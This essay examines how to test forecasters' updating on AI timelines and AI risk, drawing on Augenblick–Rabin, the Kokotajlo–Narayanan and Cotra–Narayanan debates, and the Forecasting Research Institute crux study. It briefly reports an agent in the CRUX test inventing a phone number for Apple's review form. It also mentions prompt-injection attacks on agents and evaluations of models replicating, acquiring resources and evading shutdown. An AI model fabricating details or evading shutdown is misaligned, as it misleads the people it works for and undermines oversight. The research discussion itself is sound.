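A long record of someone's credences can show whether they change their mind too much, even if they never announced a rule for updating. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test based on the idea that people who update rationally should, on average, become more certain as they change their minds. The test compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in a credence, with the reduction in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

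To see why, take one change, from p₀ to p₁. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to (2p₀ − 1)(p₀ − p₁). By conservation of expected evidence, p₀ − p₁ averages to zero, so the difference does too. In the running example, movement and the reduction in uncertainty both average about 0.042. From the first forecast until the answer is known, total expected movement equals the initial uncertainty, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the example.

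A forecaster who went from 20% to 50% and back, twice, would have a movement of 0.36. That is more than double the expected total, but it is weak evidence of irrational updating, because a rational person can receive misleading evidence. Augenblick and Rabin give bounds for a single record in the 2019 working-paper version. Under a cautious formula there, movement would have to exceed about 2.2 to reject rational updating at the usual 5% level, which would take 25 jumps between 20% and 50%.

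They therefore recommend pooling many records. They examined 593,218 probability judgements that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty warranted. Random reporting errors could explain this only if they were implausibly large. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to show excess movement in the second. In sports markets on the betting exchange Betfair, movement was only about 5% too high once they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

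Excess movement may depend on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise their forecasts too much after each minor model release and too little after a result that clearly distinguishes short timelines from long ones. The two errors could partly cancel out in a measure of total movement.

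The test can also fail to detect someone who ignores a piece of evidence entirely, because their credences look like those of a rational person who never received it. A forecaster could announce a large update, see the named observation, leave their forecast unchanged and show no excess movement.

Applying the test to AI timelines requires repeated credences in one fixed claim, such as "AGI by the end of 2039". Many forecasters publish a median year instead, and a rational forecaster's expected future median can differ from their current one. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to AGI in 2030 and 40% to AGI in 2060, and expects to learn next year which is right. Their median is 2030 now, but their expected median next year is 0.6 × 2030 + 0.4 × 2060, or 2042. Their mean is 2042 now, and so is their expected mean next year, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that even a record of means can't be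 tested without information about how uncertain the forecaster was. So the repeated shortening of published dates, which 80,000 Hours found in every group it compared, doesn't by itself show that anyone updated badly.

Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036, a fixed deadline, rose from 15% to 35% between 2020 and 2022. Beforehand, she could have given that rise a probability of at most 43%. Its movement was 0.04, while her uncertainty increased by 0.10. That counts as excess movement, but so does any single rise from below 50%, however good the reason for it. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before relying on their main test, which would take 75 changes the size of Cotra's. Collecting them from 75 people who answered the same question would help much less than 75 independent changes, because those people would mostly be reacting to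 the same AI news.

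## Why few observations separate short and long timelines

Suppose two forecasters agree that E, the observation in the running example, is four times as likely if AGI will arrive by the deadline as if it won't. One starts at 50% and the other at 6%, as Kokotajlo and Erdil did in the 2023 dialogue. When E occurs, the first moves to 80% and the second to about 20%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 44 percentage points to about 60.

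To see why they don't converge, write a and b for their starting odds and L for the likelihood ratio they share. After E, the ratio between their odds is

(L × a) / (L × b) = a / b

The first forecaster's odds are about 16 times the second's both before and after E. Each forecaster adds the same log L to their log-odds, so the difference between them stays the same however much evidence they share. The gap in percentage points can still change. From these starting points, a factor of 4 widens it about as far as any factor could, and if E occurs, only a factor above 16 would bring it below the original 44 points. If E doesn't occur, the forecasts fall to 20% and 1.6%, which are closer in percentage points, but the odds still differ by a factor of about 16.

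In the March 2025 podcast *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, Matthew Barnett, then Erdil's colleague at Epoch, suggested that he and Erdil had started from different priors and had been updating in the same way ever since. Erdil's median for economic growth above 5% a year, sustained for a couple of years, was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15 years away. Before Erdil knew much about AI, he might have put growth of 30% a year two centuries away, whereas Barnett had expected something similar in the late 21st century.

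An onlooker can judge which forecaster to trust by comparing the probabilities they gave E. The forecaster at 50% gave E a probability of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%, or 50%. The one at 6% gave it 0.06 × 80% + 0.94 × 20%, or about 24%. If E occurs, it therefore favors the short-timeline forecaster by a factor of only about 2.1, which would take an onlooker who trusted both equally to 68%. If E doesn't occur, that favors the long-timeline forecaster by a factor of about 1.5. A stronger signpost could favor the short-timeline forecaster by more, but the factor can't exceed 50/6, or about 8, even for an observation that could happen only if AGI was on its way, or for the arrival of AGI itself.

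E would bring the two forecasters together only if it moved the long-timeline forecaster's odds by a larger factor than the short-timeline forecaster's. It would help the onlooker only if one forecaster expected it much more than the other did. People on both sides have looked for such observations and found few.

### The same predictions for the next few years

Two widely read pieces from April 2025 disagree about how fast AI will change the world. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform the world over decades, as electricity did. In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. *Common Ground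 between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by people from both writing teams, reports that they were surprised to find none.

They all thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also agreed that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors in the group only barely agreed, since their medians were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

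High benchmark scores therefore do little to settle this dispute. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models have started to saturate most major benchmarks. Both camps had said this might happen, so neither had much reason to change its mind.

But the agreement may be shallower than it looks, because much of it is about what is possible. Two people can both call an outcome possible when one gives it a 30% chance and the other 90%. If it then happened, that would favor the second person's view by a factor of 3, more than E provides in the running example. Two people can likewise both say they wouldn't be surprised by a failed flight booking while giving it quite different probabilities. The workshop was also meant to find strong disagreements, so it could have missed several mild ones that would add up to useful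 evidence.

### A disagreement about later steps

Kokotajlo and Narayanan ran into the same problem when they debated on the Limitless Podcast in 2025. Kokotajlo asked Narayanan where his own scenario would diverge from *AI 2027* if he wrote one. Narayanan answered that the world would look more or less the same in 2027 as in 2025, and Kokotajlo agreed. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the big changes of 2027 take place inside AI companies, where AI first automates coding and then the rest of AI research. The wider economy changes only in 2028.

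Narayanan divides the path from a new technology to its effects on society into four steps. Developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and finally business models, laws and norms adapt. He expects the last step to be the slowest. Kokotajlo accepted that such bottlenecks exist and said they explain why AI has had so little effect so far. But he thought an army of superintelligences could get through them and fully automate the economy in about a year. He based this on how quickly the United States converted its factories in the Second World War, and on his impression that SpaceX makes progress about five times as fast as Boeing. Narayanan replied that speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as bottlenecks. For example, the internet let people look up facts instantly but didn't make knowledge work ten times as productive.

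The two therefore disagree most about how quickly institutions would adopt a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. Evidence about today's AI bears on this only indirectly. Both men expected hospitals and law firms to adopt chatbots slowly, so slow adoption would not favor either view. *Common Ground* likewise reports that its authors agree AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it would not be one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade.

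In a discussion with Barnett, Erdil said that the most informative news for him had been revenue. By March 2025 he thought the leading laboratories would be earning $30 billion to $100 billion a year in 2028 or 2029, several years earlier than he had forecast in 2023. He also admitted that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics in 2023, when he thought AI might take about twice as long to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as now seemed likely. He had since cut his median for AI that can do any remote job from 40 years to 30.

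He gave mathematics less weight because he thought the economy depends much more on what he called agency, the ability to carry out ordinary tasks competently and adapt plans when circumstances change. Mathematicians are a tiny part of the workforce, and their work is one of perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks in science. Progress on agency seemed much slower to him. One of Anthropic's Claude models had needed about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, although it had seen many walkthroughs and could have told a human player what to do. Barnett had noticed something similar when he used an AI agent for routine work on the web. It got stuck on some pages, though he thought a language model could have explained how to get past them.

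Erdil also gave an evolutionary argument that agency would come late. People differ enormously at chess, and chess programs needed roughly a 100,000-fold gain from computing power and better software to go from a decent club player to a world champion. He inferred that evolution had never optimized people for chess. Nearly everyone can plan a day or handle objects, which suggests that evolution has heavily optimized these abilities and that they will be harder to reproduce. He called this a tendency with counterexamples.

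If Erdil is right, a breakthrough in mathematics should hardly change his timeline. Someone who expects AI to transform the world mainly by automating research could reasonably treat it as important, and their disagreement would then grow. If the forecaster at 50% multiplies their odds by 4 and the forecaster at 6% leaves theirs unchanged, the ratio between their odds rises from 16 to 63. Revenue is more promising evidence, because Erdil considers it relevant and had predicted slower growth.

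Barnett also asked why Erdil didn't "update all the way" to Barnett's timeline if all his recent updates had shortened his own. Erdil said he hadn't updated enough times to suspect a bias. His reply is reasonable, because a median can move in a predictable direction even if the forecaster updates correctly. A run of updates in one direction also doesn't show where they should stop, so it gives Erdil no reason to adopt Barnett's date in particular.

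### Observations that would change Narayanan's mind

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra and Narayanan tried more directly to name observations that would distinguish their views. Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, because AI systems have to learn to handle unusual cases, and much of that learning has to happen in real organizations doing real tasks. In his view, progress is especially slow where mistakes have serious consequences, because people don't want a system to practice on them. Cotra asked what would happen if AI could instead learn mostly from games, code and simulations, where data is easy to collect, and then apply what it had learned to messier work.

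Narayanan agreed that strong transfer of this kind would count against his view. He said the most convincing experiment would be to develop some real-world ability entirely or mostly in a laboratory. His examples were driving a car, planning a wedding, and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

Cotra then proposed a hypothetical agent that a small engineering team had made reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding. It was too slow and expensive to sell because it had to triple-check everything. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He had seen no evidence that developers could achieve this reliability just by using more computing power at the time.

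He also agreed that he would change his evaluation significantly if a general-purpose assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it. He said people had expected such agents soon after GPT-4 but had then run into about half a dozen barriers, including unreliability, cost and attacks that hide malicious instructions in the text an agent reads. He would want to understand how developers had overcome them all within a year or two.

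Finally, Cotra imagined looking inside AI companies and finding that staff deferred to AI systems across very broad areas. The systems would work at the level of team leads, make procurement decisions and move significant amounts of money. Narayanan called this "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views.

These answers are more specific than "it would change my mind", but neither Narayanan nor Cotra gave a probability for any of the observations. All four would move Narayanan towards Cotra's view, and she named nothing comparable that would move her towards his. By conservation of expected evidence, Narayanan should become somewhat more confident in his view if the observations don't occur, but the change may be tiny if he thought they were unlikely whichever view is right. People asked what would change their mind tend to pick something they think is very unlikely,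 so most of these observations don't occur, and their absence requires little change in anyone's forecast.

Cotra had another reason to treat the lack of a great AI assistant as only weak evidence against short timelines. She feared that AI companies would use their systems mainly for AI research and chip design, and would make only enough money to keep going. They might put off building a great assistant because it would become much easier once AI had sped up their research. The more likely she thought this was, the less the lack of an assistant would count against short timelines, although she had told Kokotajlo that it counted for something.

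### Evidence that arrives too late

If companies behave as Cotra fears, the useful evidence will be inside them. She suggested looking at controlled trials of how much AI raises employees' productivity, and at logs and surveys of how employees use it. She didn't expect outsiders to get that much access. Narayanan strongly supported more transparency, but thought her scenario unlikely because companies need to deploy their systems to improve them.

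The clearest evidence against Narayanan would be the arrival of superintelligence. On the Limitless Podcast, he said that if it came by the end of 2027, he would have been "massively wrong" about timelines. *Common Ground* likewise says that the normal-technology view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. But Kokotajlo thinks that people need to intervene before companies have an army of superintelligences and are using it to lobby governments. If the world reached that stage, he said, he would probably give up and spend time with his family. On his view, the evidence that would settle the argument would come too late to be much use.

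Short timelines also take a long time to refute. Kokotajlo could imagine the current wave of progress petering out, leaving many useful applications but no automated AI research. Yet he and his co-authors expect the world of early 2029 to look basically like the present, so an uneventful 2028 would be only weak evidence against short timelines.

Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about whether there would be a warning before AI gained a dangerous capability. Cotra described a trial in which high-school students turn out to be able to make smallpox with an AI system talking them through it. Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would show how close AI was getting, so that governments could respond gradually. Cotra asked what to do if the first trial gave this result. Narayanan could then see a case for some version of a pause, if the evidence was compelling and a pause would really keep the capability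 from attackers. Cotra pointed out that by then people might wish they had restricted openly available models two years earlier.

Narayanan thinks progress will be continuous, partly by default and partly because good measurement can make it so. He argued that people who want costly interventions should be able to name something measurable in the real world that changes gradually as the danger grows. Otherwise, their argument has the same structure as a warning that aliens might land tomorrow. This request is reasonable, but some short-timeline forecasters can't meet it because they think the most important changes will be hidden or sudden. That belief could be true, but it also keeps evidence from counting against their forecast.

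### Narrow tests and vague questions

Most of the observations that Narayanan accepted are hard to turn into tests. Cotra looked for a reproducible measure of how well AI learns new things from little data and found nothing satisfactory. Testers need to know that a model is learning something new, but companies don't reveal their training data. Narayanan suggested testing whether a model can learn a language from a phrasebook. Cotra had seen a paper that tried this, but its standard for success was lower than fluency.

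In 2024, a similar test failed to settle an argument between the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and François Chollet, who created ARC, a set of visual puzzles that tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. According to *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, Patel pointed out that Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Chollet doubted that this showed efficient generalization, because a model that generalized efficiently should also solve his much simpler puzzles.

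Patel and Chollet disagreed about the puzzles too. The best score on the hidden set at the time was 34%. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman had reached it by training a language model on millions of synthetic puzzles and letting it adjust itself to each new puzzle during the test. Patel offered this as evidence that language models could do well. Chollet thought it showed that a model has to keep learning during the test, which ordinary language models don't do. When Patel asked what would change his mind, Chollet said he would want to see a model adapt on the fly to something truly new, and that it mattered how a system had reached its score. This condition is closer to what Chollet cares about than a score would be, but an outsider can't tell whether a model has met it without knowing what the model was trained on.

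Realistic tests avoid some of these problems but introduce others. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had AI agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The result cost about $20,000 and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. Kapoor and colleagues think opinions of such projects diverged so sharply in part because it wasn't clear what the projects were measuring. The compiler was impressive evidence that agents could work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but it was less impressive as software, and users complained of basic faults.

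Kapoor and 16 other researchers, including Narayanan, have started a project called CRUX to run more tests of this kind. Its members differ in what they expect from AI, though none of them wrote *AI 2027*. In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent most of the rest checking whether Apple had made a decision.

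This resembles the reliable but expensive agent that Narayanan said would convince him, though on a much simpler task. But the agent lost track of its login details, so a person had to step in, and it invented a phone number for Apple's review form. Someone who wants to know whether AI can do nearly the whole job will see a success, while someone deciding whether to leave it unsupervised may care most about the phone number. The researchers judged the run by whether the app reached the store, which doesn't determine how far anyone should change their AGI forecast. They also acknowledge that a single run is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed.

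### Judging whole worldviews

Forecasters usually ask about events with clear yes-or-no answers, which Narayanan thinks leads them to questions that are too narrow. In his conversation with Cotra, he proposed setting out several worldviews, collecting many indicators and predictions for each, and using human judgement to decide which fits best. He thinks people could use this method to test a claim such as "the outside world limits the speed of AI development", which is too imprecise for a question on a forecasting site.

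With several indicators, no single observation has to be decisive. Suppose each of ten indicators has a 60% chance of occurring if timelines are short and a 40% chance if they are long. If seven occur and three don't, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5^7 / 1.5^3, or about 5, in favor of short timelines. That is more than twice the ratio an onlooker gets from E. But if all ten indicators depend mostly on how fast the leading models improve, the true ratio could be much closer to 1.5.

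The calculation also needs a probability from each side for every indicator. Narayanan was reluctant to provide even a single scenario when Kokotajlo asked. He said it would be only one sample from a very broad range of futures, because so much depends on what people and governments decide to do. That may be true, but if a worldview is compatible with such a broad range, almost nothing can count against it. Its supporters have to say which futures are more likely, even if they don't choose one.

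It is also unclear who should judge. Supporters of either view are poor candidates because, as *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges, it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another. Uncommitted judges might give different verdicts depending on which side spoke last. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* reported that their median date for superintelligence had depended heavily on whom they had talked to most recently. It was decades away after they talked to some people, and less than ten years away after they talked to Kokotajlo. Judges would also have to decide how much each indicator matters, which is much of what Erdil and those more impressed by mathematics disagree about.

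In a stricter version, both sides would agree on the indicators and deadlines in advance and publish their probabilities, including how likely each related indicator is given the others. The judges would decide only whether each indicator had occurred, and the likelihood ratio would follow from the published numbers. This would restore some of the precision that Narayanan wanted to relax, but it could still include broad questions, such as whether an AI system had learned a real-world job mostly in simulation, as long as both sides accepted the judges' decision.

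*Common Ground* mentions joint work in progress on metrics to distinguish its two futures. One reader suggested a case that would be difficult for any such metric: by 2027, AI does 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research, including most of the engineering, but people still have to come up with the important ideas. A short-timeline forecaster could say that full automation is close, and a long-timeline forecaster could say that this is the next bottleneck. If neither wrote down in advance how likely they thought this outcome was, both can say they expected it.

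## A formal search for observations that would settle a dispute about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people from two opposing camps to look together for observations that could settle their dispute about AI risk, and it collected probabilities from both camps for each one. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. In this format, called an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together, usually with a moderator, to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would move each side.

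The dispute was about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, not when AGI will arrive. The study counted as a catastrophe either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Its method works for any yes-or-no hypothesis, including "AGI by the end of 2039". Its particular questions may not be useful for forecasting AGI's arrival, because a feat that shows AGI is near would not necessarily make anyone expect a catastrophe.

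### How the study collected its questions

The eleven sceptics all took part in the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, where they gave AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put that chance above 10%. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

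Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour. Nearly all the questions resolve by 2030.

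For each question, participants estimated the probability that an event, C, would happen and the probability of a catastrophe, U, if it did. The organisers used conservation of expected evidence to calculate the probability of U if C did not happen.

### Value of information

The value of information of a question measures how far its answer is expected to move one person's forecast. It starts from the distance between a new credence q and an old credence p:

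D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

This is how much a forecaster expects to gain in logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, by switching from p to q if q is right. The value of information averages it over the two answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × D(P(U | not-C), P(U))

The study uses base-10 logarithms rather than plain differences because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%.

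In the running example, the forecaster at 20% thinks E is 32% likely and would move to 50% if E happens and to 5.9% if it doesn't. The distances from 20% to these credences are 0.097 and 0.035, so the value of information is 0.32 × 0.097 + 0.68 × 0.035, or 0.055. Learning whether the hypothesis is true would have a value of 0.217, so E provides about 25% of the maximum. These percentages allow comparisons between people who start from very different credences.

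An alarming event can score very low if people consider it improbable. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% after two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people, but gave such incidents only about a 0.2% chance by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags and list them separately.

### Value of discrimination

The value of discrimination measures how far an answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. If their credences are a and b, the study measures their disagreement as D(a, b) + D(b, a), which simplifies to

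(a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

The value of discrimination is two people's current disagreement minus their expected disagreement once they learn whether C is true. It is negative if learning this is expected to increase their disagreement. Since the two people may differ on how likely C is, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds.

One of the hour-long questions asked whether ARC Evals (now METR) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade being shut down. Blake, a sceptic, put the probability at 15%, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 31.5% (all names are aliases). Their compromise is about 22%.

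| | Blake's credence in catastrophe | Yael's credence in catastrophe | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Weighting by the compromise probability gives an expected gap of just under 22 points, about one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure, the disagreement falls by 5.35%, which is the source of the study's best-known result, that a top crux should close about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.2 points, which is 5.35% of the current 22.7-point gap.

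On Yael's own probabilities, however, the gap should not narrow at all. Yael's expected credence after the answer is still 22.9%, as conservation of expected evidence requires, and Blake's hardly changes. The one-point reduction arises only because the calculation uses a lower probability for the finding than Yael does. More generally, if two people agree on how likely C is, and the more worried one will stay more worried whether or not C turns out to be true, C can't be expected to narrow the gap between them in percentage points.

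An ideal crux is an event whose probability is the main thing two people disagree about. In an example from the study, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't, but Alice thinks such growth is 1% likely and Bob thinks it is 44% likely. Once they learn whether it happened, they will agree almost completely about the risk of extinction.

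A score can be high even when people interpret the evidence the same way. For example, the forecasters at 50% and 6% both give E a likelihood ratio of 4. They can expect E to remove about a quarter of their disagreement on this measure, even though the ratio between their odds never changes.

### The questions that moved each camp

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk, rather than anything the sceptics had said. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the study began.

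Scholars who take part in adversarial collaborations often report more change in belief than this. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

The table gives each camp's median answers to five of the questions. The "if yes" columns show the credence in catastrophe. The two medians in a pair may come from different people.

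| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: if yes | Concerned: chance | Concerned: if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% | 1.0% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Evaluators find replication, resource acquisition and shutdown evasion | 1% | 1.0% | 25% | 25% |
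| Major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

Each camp's most informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics these were superforecasters, and for the concerned they were alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly regarded such a change as a sign that new evidence had emerged. But the change is a poor signpost because it doesn't identify that evidence. And if every superforecaster waited for the median superforecaster's view to change, none of them would change their minds.

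Even these questions provided only 1.15% of the maximum value of information for the median sceptic and 2.43% for the median concerned participant. When the organisers picked the best question for each individual, the medians were 9.5% for sceptics and 5.3% for concerned participants. E in the running example provides 25%, which is more than any question the typical participant found in eight weeks.

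The question about researchers would also be expected to widen the gap. Riley, a concerned participant, thought it 20% likely that the researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's own forecast would fall from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Claire thought the halving only 1% likely, so the compromise probability is low and the expected disagreement grows by about 10%.

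The question about replication and shutdown was the best for reducing disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Most of the expected reduction comes from the case in which evaluators find nothing and the median concerned participant drops from 25% to about 23%, so the two sides wouldn't meet at a middle figure. A positive finding would multiply the median sceptic's credence by ten, but that sceptic gives such a finding only a 1% chance.

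Six questions had no value for the median person in either camp. One was about US economic growth, and another was about whether AI would write published review articles and top-ten apps without human help. Many participants saw little connection between growth and catastrophe, and some noted that the US economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s. Someone forecasting when AGI will arrive could reasonably value both questions more highly.

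### What explains the rest of the gap

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the dispute. At the end of the study, each camp listed the other's best arguments, and most matched what the other camp had written. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned camp's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

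That omission concerns the burden of proof. Sceptics tended to treat extinction as the end of a long chain of unlikely steps, so they multiplied the probabilities and got a tiny number. Concerned participants tended to do the same for survival. Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something much smarter than themselves. A finding about AI in 2030 can't easily settle which outcome to treat as the default.

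Both camps thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned camp. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robotics to lag behind, and companies or governments to hold back some powerful systems. As in Kokotajlo's disagreement with Narayanan, much of the dispute concerns what happens after AI becomes capable.

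Sceptics and the concerned gave similar probabilities to a broader set of bad outcomes occurring within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The median was 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The figures for the period before 2100 were further apart, at 7.6% and 35%.

Participants disagreed about whether some evidence should raise or lower their credence in catastrophe. The organisers asked whether global growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2070. The concerned camp gave this a median probability of 43%, and the sceptics gave it 2%. Ten participants said such growth would raise their credence in catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. There should be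 less disagreement of this kind about AGI timelines, since explosive growth would shorten almost anyone's.

### Problems with the study

With eleven people in each camp, most of the rankings could be due to chance, though several of the concerned camp's top questions held up in the study's uncertainty analysis. The organisers also chose people because they disagreed strongly. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, so no question could be expected to move that person much. Forecasters like the three in the 2023 dialogue, who gave probabilities of 50%, 20% and 6% for AGI by some date, have more uncertainty to resolve and might find better questions.

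The 5% figure also applies to only a single question. Nobody gave a credence conditional on several events together, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap a decade of related news could close.

The wording of the questions also mattered. Both camps thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown, but a question about peer-reviewed demonstrations of this scored zero, partly because some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong found several of the study's definitions confusing. The reader also thought one criterion was much harder to meet than the others for models that need specialised hardware, because a person would need a team of engineers.

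The conditional forecasts were unstable. In the ten-minute version of the question about deadly AI incidents, the concerned participants' median forecast would have risen to 37% if the incidents happened. In the hour-long version, it would have fallen to 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some participants may have reasoned that surviving such incidents would prompt governments to act. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would change their forecasts little, although three of them cited policy when they lowered their forecasts during the study.

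### The questions that have resolved

None of the institute's publications discussed here reports that any of the study's own 2030 questions has resolved, or that anyone has asked participants for new forecasts. Most questions can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the deadline, so any results before then will overrepresent events that happened.

The institute has, however, scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament in which all the sceptics took part. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI progressed faster than most participants expected. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to this happening by then and domain experts had given 8.6%, so the result favors the experts by a factor of 3.7. Results on three language and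 mathematics benchmarks each favored them by a factor of between 2 and 3.5. The combined factor would be about 65 if the four results were independent, but they are closely related, so the true figure is much lower.

These results weaken another reader's argument about the 2023 study. The reader thought that when a complicated argument fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record, that is strong evidence against it. The superforecasters were less accurate than the other group on AI. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much accurate forecasts about 2030 should increase trust in a forecaster's views about 2100.

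## The argument that a forecaster is bound by an announced rule

The forecaster in the running example is at 20% and has announced that they will move to 50% if an AI system passes a certain test. Suppose a system passes and they publish 35% instead. They have multiplied their odds by about 2.2, but the announced move would have multiplied them by 4. The argument that they have made a mistake has three premises.

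1. When the forecaster announced the rule, 50% was their credence in H given E.
2. It is a bad plan to respond to E with any credence in H other than one's current credence in H given E.
3. On the day, the forecaster learns E and nothing else that bears on H.

The conclusion is that the forecaster should now be at 50%.

The second premise is conditionalization, stated as a rule about plans. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives the philosopher David Lewis's conclusion as the claim that a person ought to plan to update by conditioning on the new evidence.

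The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, because the second premise is about a plan the forecaster makes beforehand and the conclusion is about the credence they hold afterwards. The argument also needs the premise that people should carry out a plan that was sound when they made it, which several philosophers deny.

The argument also depends on what "bound" means. The forecaster may be rationally required to move to 50%. They may have promised their readers to do so, in which case stopping at 35% breaks that promise even if 35% is a reasonable thing to believe. Or they may be free to publish 35% as long as they explain why they didn't move to 50%.

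### Whether the announcement reports a credence

A forecaster might announce 50% because it is a round number or sounds open-minded, when their real credence in H given E is 40%. Conditionalizing on E would then take them to 40%, so the first premise would be false. This is a real possibility with timelines, since few people have a settled conditional credence before someone asks for it. Kokotajlo, for example, called the numbers he gave in the 2023 dialogue a first pass.

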